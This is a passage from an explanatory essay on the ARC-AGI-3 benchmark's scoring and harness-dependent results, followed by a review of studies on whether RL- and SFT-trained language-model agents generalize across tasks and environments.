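$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

The foundation sets h to the median number of actions taken by the people who finished the level. At launch, it used the second-lowest number, which was a harder standard. If h is 20 and the agent takes 40 actions, the level score is (20/40)² = 25%. An agent that takes 100 actions scores 4%. The foundation stops agents at about that point because it limits them to five times the human median.

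The limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the total. The technical report is inconsistent about this limit. Its text caps a level's score at 115%, but its formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132%.

Later levels count more. In a game with n levels, of which the agent finishes the first k, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

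An invented agent that finishes three of five levels might do as follows:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 2.25/15 = 15%, although it finished 60% of the levels. The first term in the formula caps its score at 6/15 = 40%, however quickly it finished those three levels. The benchmark score is the average score across all games.

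Squaring penalizes extra actions heavily, so a player who finishes every level with 1.5 times the baseline number of actions scores only 44%. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games, so an AI score below 50% does not necessarily mean that people play much better.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

The best models scored less than 1% at launch. Some of their mistakes came from their training data. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, describes models that mistook the game for Pac-Man or Battleship and did not correct the mistake. Two later models also scored below 1%, with 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

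Scores then rose quickly. The two columns of results below are for different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and keeps its records.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
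| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July score for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the December scores come from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, written by Kamradt for ARC Prize, also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The 96% figure must be for the Provider Adapter, because an agent that beat the human baseline on that many levels would score well above 62.7%.

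### What the two harnesses keep

A model has no memory of its own between requests. It knows about earlier turns only what the harness sends back to it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness worked in July:

1. The harness sends the model the current screen, along with earlier moves and the model's earlier replies.
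2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that contains its next action and any notes.
3. The harness carries out the action and keeps the reply, but throws away the private reasoning.
4. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

The model therefore has to work out the game again from its own notes on every turn, and in a long game it also loses its early experiments. The Provider Adapter changes steps 3 and 4. It keeps the private reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the history with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

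OpenAI tried these two changes with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with different amounts of reasoning. These are the scores and the total costs, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

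| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning helped a lot. It even lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

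That result is strange if the adapter helps mainly by preserving reasoning. If the model really did no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, and the advantage must have come from something else, perhaps better handling of long histories. Testing with each setting switched on separately would settle this.

### Which number describes the model

OpenAI argues that the higher score is the better measure of its models because a harness that discards their earlier reasoning tests a system nobody uses. The company trains its models to use that reasoning, and its products keep it and summarize long conversations. A footnote to *GPT-6 Astra* adds that these two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

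ARC Prize wanted every model to have the same minimal interface. In April, it said that official scores would use no special harness, because a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games. For example, researchers at Duke University used three public games to develop a harness that lets a model search its own history with Python code. The harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, TR87, but in the game BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

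This is a good reason to distrust a harness built around particular games, but it doesn't apply well to the Provider Adapter, which contains no game strategies. The foundation also predicted in its technical report that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside commercial models, as chain-of-thought prompting had. By September the foundation was publishing both scores, and Kamradt described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

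Constantin objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Astra used the adapter and Sol used the standard harness. Many reports made this comparison, including one from Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web, and OpenAI's launch page lists the two scores side by side. With the standard harness for both, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous.

Even the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, wrote of Astra that several reports suggested "a genuine advance", according to a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*. ARC Prize had found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact symbolic shorthand and planned with them. Marcus took this as vindication because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But he objected when others concluded that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has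 Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced this, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI either.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. An agent that has to infer hidden rules needs a record of what it has tried, just as a robot in unknown gravity needs to remember its last few steps. The standard harness lets the model keep this record only in its notes, so the standard score depends partly on how well the model takes notes. The 99.9% score is a better measure of what GPT-6 Astra can do in normal use. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, especially now that the adapter scores are too close to 100% to separate the best ones. However, the restriction to notes is an unusual handicap that may hurt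 some models more than others.

### What a high score on hidden games rules out

An agent can't replay a stored solution to a game that nobody outside the foundation has seen, and almost certainly nobody outside it has seen the fully private games. The semi-private games are a little less secure, because every test sends their screens through a company's servers, and the foundation has tested many models on them since March.

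The Kaggle competition is a useful check because its programs run offline and can't leak the hidden games through a company's servers. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, so a system can do well on hidden games without such a leak. However, because Tufa Labs built its program for this benchmark, the result doesn't show how a general-purpose model would do on the fully private games.

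Even when the test games are hidden, a developer could generate thousands of similar turn-based grid games and train a model on them, much as the foundation suspects happened with the puzzles. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones, which is a good defence against practice on the public set but a weaker one against practice on a very wide range of invented games. OpenAI's footnote covers only the harness settings, not the training data.

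In *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method*, Miessler says he can't rule out contamination in his own wins on the public games without games made after the model's training data ends. New games would help, but they wouldn't be enough if they used the same grid, keys and style of rules, because a model could have practised on that style without having seen any of the games.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and only 38.3% on the easier public games with OpenAI's preferred settings. Its high scores on hidden puzzles evidently didn't mean that it could learn unfamiliar games. Similarly, a high score on the games might not mean that a model can do the tasks in the next benchmark. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

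In Chollet's terms, ARC-AGI-3 can provide evidence of broad generalization at most. All its games use a grid, a small set of actions and the same kinds of basic concepts, so the range of tasks is known.

### Learning during a game

An ARC-AGI-3 game counts as a zero-shot test for a model with fixed weights, even if the model works out every rule as it plays. Some entrants don't keep their weights fixed. StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in 2025, trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

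Even with fixed weights, an agent can succeed in two different ways. Suppose that touching a blue tile opens a door, and the human baseline for the level is 20 actions. One agent has practised on hundreds of games with tiles and doors, guesses the rule from the first screen and finishes in 12 actions. Another has never encountered anything similar, so it tries each key, touches several objects, notices the door and finishes in 25 actions. The first agent gets the maximum score for the level and the second gets (20/25)² = 64%, even though the second learned more during the level and had less relevant experience to draw on.

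The ARC-AGI-3 score falls short of Chollet's definition of intelligence because it counts only the actions taken during the test, while his formula divides by all of a system's relevant experience and everything its developers built in. Earlier practice therefore doesn't count against a system, and can even look like efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation relies on the novelty of the games to keep such practice from helping, because outsiders can't measure how much relevant experience a commercial model has had. Human testers also have experience of other games, but far less than a model could get in training.

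Records of play can provide evidence that an agent is learning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the Kaggle contest. The system's agents test guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions, then save the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. They don't train any weights on the test games. In one of Miessler's games, an agent planned its 21st move to distinguish between two theories about an enemy chasing it. An agent that already knew the rules would have had no reason to run this test.

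The number of actions an agent takes could also help show whether it is learning a game or recognizing it. For each game, the foundation estimates the fewest actions a player who already knew the rules would need. People need more than that on their first attempt, and the difference is roughly the number of actions they use to find out the rules. If an agent came close to the minimum on its first attempt at a game with hidden rules, it would probably be recognizing the game rather than learning it. A more direct test would be to swap two of the keys partway through a level. An agent that learns from what it sees should notice and adjust within a few moves, while one that relies on familiar rules may keep pressing the wrong key.

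## Whether training language-model agents in one environment helps in another

A language-model agent takes in and produces text, so researchers can train it in a web shop and then test it in a very different environment, such as a simulated kitchen, without changing its network. But its pretraining data may already have included text about the test environment. In most studies of these agents, "unseen" means only that the agent was not trained on the test cases after pretraining.

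### What is new to the agent

Suppose an agent has learned to buy products in one online shop. A tester can change at least four things:

- **Task:** a different product in the same shop
- **Environment:** a different shop, with its own pages and rules
- **Interface:** the same shop, but the agent has to pick items by number instead of by name
- **Domain:** maths problems or household chores instead of shopping

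Papers differ in what they count as a new environment or a new domain. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for agents to share notes that help them in "unseen environments". One of its tests uses new room layouts in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, which games researchers would call new levels. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts even a move from Amazon to eBay as in-domain, and uses "cross-domain" for a move from shopping to maths. It notes that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes concerns in-domain generalization.

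Kapoor and colleagues argue in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out cases should differ from the training cases. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks by apparent purpose and checked whether each held out the right thing:

| What the benchmark is for | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that do |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New cases from the same source | 1 of 1 |
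| One task under changing conditions | Cases from a different source | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Even this count is generous, because it includes benchmarks whose designers had only announced such a test set.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next. Its developers had written procedures for particular WebArena tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, the agent adds "/user/" and the name to the web address. This is a sensible way to build an agent for known tasks, but it makes the score poor evidence of how the agent would do on another website. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than contamination, because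 developers can program knowledge of the test directly into an agent.

### One rule in training, another in the test

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model's own successful attempts. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared how well the two methods prepare a model for a changed rule. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and images, on two tasks.

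The first is a card game in which the model has to combine the values of four cards into 24, using each card once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, while in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With a jack, a king and two twos, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 is right under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different answer, such as 11 + 13 + 2 − 2. The prompt always stated the current rule.

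In the second task, the model followed written instructions through the streets of a real city. It chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. These are the scores under the changed rule, for versions of each task with text only and with images:

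| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are the percentage of individual steps that were correct, so they overstate how often the model reached its destination. If a route has ten steps and mistakes are independent, 91.8% accuracy per step gives a 43% chance of a perfect route, and 80.8% gives 12%. The card-game figures are success rates for whole hands, and 15% is still poor. Reinforcement learning made the model somewhat better under the new rule, while SFT removed most of the ability the model started with.

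The same pattern appeared when the pictures changed instead of the rule. Training on only black cards raised the score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and lowered it to 13.7% with SFT.

Whether reinforcement learning worked depended on how much SFT came first. Without any SFT, all the runs failed because the original model gave rambling answers that couldn't be scored. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new one. The model could also revise its answers using feedback from a checking program. With ten tries, its score under the changed rule in the card game rose by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points with one try, so practice in correcting mistakes may explain part of reinforcement learning's advantage.

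These experiments don't fully support the word "memorizes" in the paper's title. Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a low score under a new rule doesn't measure that. A model that still answers "northeast" when only "left" and "right" are allowed may have learned a rule that works on any street, as long as the permitted answers stay the same. It would then be more like the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin than like a stored list of routes.

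### Giving both methods the same amount of data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that such comparisons give SFT less data than reinforcement learning. In their own reinforcement learning run, the model could learn from all eight of its attempts at each question, while ordinary SFT would get one correct answer per question.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths questions and tested it on twelve benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning, from science exams to planning. (Qwen2.5 models can improve on maths benchmarks even when coin flips decide the rewards, so the scores outside maths are more informative.) Reinforcement learning raised the average on the twelve benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. The researchers then matched the SFT data to the reinforcement learning run in four ways:

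1. **Questions:** one correct answer to each question, where they could get one. This gave about 15,000 examples.
2. **Solvable questions:** one correct answer to each question that the model had solved at least once during reinforcement learning, for about 10,000 examples.
3. **Correct answers:** as many correct answers to each question as the run had produced, for 39,623 examples.
4. **All answers:** the same set plus 98,641 wrong answers, for about 138,000 examples.

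Performance outside maths improved at each step. With the third data set it was slightly below that of reinforcement learning, and with the fourth it was about equal. Adding wrong answers may help because many contain correct intermediate steps.

The source of the answers mattered as much as their number. Some came from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, and others from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been through reinforcement learning. The averages on the twelve benchmarks were:

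| SFT data | Answers from Qwen3-14B | Answers from the reinforcement-learning model | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| As many answers as reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

The best mixture in the first row took 70% of its answers from the reinforcement-learning model, and the best in the second row took 90%. Training repeatedly on a smaller data set, with about the same total computation, gave lower scores, so new answers were more useful than extra passes over old ones.

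Hou and colleagues think the larger data sets help because they contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had another model label the methods in each answer and found 138, from parity arguments to generating functions. When they removed answers with rare methods from the training data, rare methods appeared in correct answers on the MMLU-Pro benchmark 40 times, down from 108. The drop shows that the model picks up rare methods from its training data, but it doesn't show how much they add to its overall score.

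SFT's lead of 44.4 to 43.8 is too small to count as a win, so the two methods are best treated as tied. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and the researchers didn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary. The scores were even closer with a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

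The tie also depends on reinforcement learning, because the best SFT data came mostly from a model already trained with it. SFT was therefore partly copying what that model had learned. When the SFT data was the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B only, SFT gained less than 3 points over the untrained model.

Some of the differences may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1%, probably because it often gave answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks with low starting scores account for about 8 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average, and better formatting could explain part of that gain too.

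### Leaving out the hardest examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer another explanation based on the data. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group of eight, so the model learns almost nothing from a question if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore automatically skips the easiest and hardest questions, while SFT trains on every question.

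In a test on images, researchers sorted the training examples by whether a model got all, some or none of eight attempts right, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each group. Training the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL on the hard photos, where every attempt failed, raised its accuracy on ordinary photos from 78.3% to 85.3% but lowered it on drawings and other artistic pictures of the same objects from 57.3% to 43.3%. Training on photos of medium difficulty, where some attempts succeeded, raised both, to 85.5% and 58.7%.

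They then compared full training runs on four out-of-distribution test sets. Ordinary SFT averaged 57.6% and reinforcement learning 59.5%. The paper reports an average of 62.1% for SFT without the hard examples, but the four scores for that method average 61.1%. Hard examples made up 13.5% of the data and changed the model's weights more than the other examples did, which may be why so few of them lowered the scores so much.

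Hou and colleagues' second matching step supports the same conclusion, because dropping the questions that the model never solved during reinforcement learning improved its reasoning outside maths. Both studies suggest that reinforcement learning generalizes better largely because the model trains on many of its own answers to questions it can sometimes solve. SFT can get much of the same benefit from similar data.

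Neither study repeated the changed-rule test. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is still good evidence that SFT on answers that all follow one rule can leave a model unable to follow another. Nobody has yet shown whether better SFT data would prevent this. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on many successful routes from the reinforcement-learning model, all written with compass directions, and then ask it to give routes using "left" and "right".

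### Training in one environment and testing in four others

A changed rule is a small step compared with a new environment. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train agents in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA asks questions that the agent answers with a search engine, TextCraft is about crafting items as in Minecraft, and BabyAI is a grid world. The fifth is ALFWorld. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

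| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the score by an average of 41.5 points in the environment where the agent trained and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3B version of the model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3 points.

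Most of the small gain in environments the model wasn't trained on comes from BabyAI, where the 7B model was already good before agent training and training in another environment added 10.6 points on average. Excluding BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain is only 1.7 points. Five of the 20 transfers lowered the score.

The largest gain came from training on SearchQA, which raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. A plausible cause is that both environments require searching. In an example from the study, the untrained agent pasted its whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product.

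The largest loss, a drop in the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI, is harder to explain. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list. But the 3B model trained with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The dependence may develop only in some training runs. Each score averages eight attempts per task, which reduces the effect of luck in the attempts but doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

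Transfer between easy and hard tasks in the same environment was much stronger. The researchers classified tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded at them. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached when trained on the hard tasks. Training on easy tasks before hard ones often gave the best results. An agent can evidently learn how a shop works from simple purchases, but most of what it learns is specific to that shop.

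### Training in several environments

Agents can learn several environments in turn without forgetting the earlier ones. When Xi and colleagues trained the WebShop agent further in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 there, slightly more than an agent trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score stayed at about 86. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mix of their tasks. High scores in these five environments show that one model can learn them all, but not that it can handle a sixth, because the agent was trained in every one of them.

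After an agent trains in two environments, three remain for measuring transfer. Training in BabyAI still reduced transfer in these tests. An agent trained only in TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored about 16 points higher on TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order.

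Liu and colleagues studied which features of a training environment help an agent perform well in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated laboratory called SciWorld, or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. The environments that transferred well gave the agent more information to sort through and tended to need more planning. Similarity between environments wasn't the main factor. Training in Sokoban prepared the agent better for SciWorld than training in ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld's tasks are far more like laboratory work.

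Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, but the researchers also tested one part of it directly. When they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, without changing the tasks, its scores in other environments consistently improved. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve those scores, even when it didn't help in the training environment. Tang and colleagues had suspected a similar effect in robots that reason before they move.

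However, the test environments in this study weren't entirely new to the model. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, and its scores were too low to show a decline, so the researchers first gave it some practice in WebShop and, for the experiments that needed it, demonstrations from SciWorld. The results therefore partly reflect how much an agent forgets, and less whether it can master something it has never tried.

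### How many environments it takes

In CoinRun, agents needed thousands of training levels before they did well on new ones. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about whole environments. Training on more tasks in one environment improves an agent's performance there, but a general agent should do well on average across many environments with different rules, much as the CMDP objective averages over levels. Improving in one environment doesn't necessarily raise that average, as the BabyAI agent's WebShop score shows.

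Several groups now generate training environments with programs to see how performance grows with the number of environments. The largest experiment is in *Agent-World* (2026), which increased the number from 0 to 1,978 and tested the agents on four separate sets of tasks that involve software tools. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the improvement coming from the first 500 environments. The score on one of the four sets, a web-search test, rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which alone would account for about half of the increase in the average.

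*EnvFactory* (2026) covers a much narrower range, training models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in 50, 75 or 85 environments. Models trained in more environments scored higher on a separate tool-use benchmark. The paper describes diminishing returns, but the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller second gain even if each added environment helped equally.

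These results are evidence of transfer because the tests weren't built from the training environments. But both training and tests mainly involve calling software tools, so the interface was fairly familiar even when the environment was new. Adding environments may also have added tasks, which could have contributed to the improvement. Mediratta and colleagues avoided this problem in Procgen by increasing the number of levels while keeping the total amount of recorded play fixed.

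*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports transfer from programming to maths. A Llama model trained on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds did better on maths benchmarks than one trained on 25,000 real ones. The two sets of problems differed in source as well as variety, so the comparison can't show that variety caused the difference.

### Benchmarks for general agents

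*OmniaBench* (2026) covers the widest range of subjects among these tests. Its 1,431 tasks fall into 354 narrow domains, grouped into 90 broader ones, and cover consumer apps, business services and office work. At its release in July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.1%. A broad benchmark like this is useful for finding where an agent is weak, and scoring well on it with a few hand-written procedures is much harder than on WebArena.

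But it measures breadth rather than transfer, because it doesn't separate training domains from test domains. A model could do well in hotel booking because it learned from other kinds of booking or because its developer trained it on thousands of hotel bookings. The interfaces also vary less than the subjects. Even file editing and running code use the same kind of tool call as everything else, so an agent never faces a change of interface like the one between BabyAI and WebShop.

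Another approach is to run the same agent software in every environment without adjusting it for any of them, as the EnvTraverse framework does in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026). This rules out STeP's method of writing separate procedures for each known task, so it is a good test of whether the software, or harness, is general. It doesn't test whether the model has learned something in one environment that helps in another, because the model may already have trained on similar environments. ARC-AGI-3 deals with that problem by keeping whole games secret, although the games all share one format.

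Making the equivalent of the five-environment table for a commercial model would require two versions of the model that differ only in whether they were trained in a given environment. Only the developer could produce them. An outside tester can build an environment that didn't exist when the model was trained and measure how well the model does there, but can't tell which part of its training was responsible for the result.
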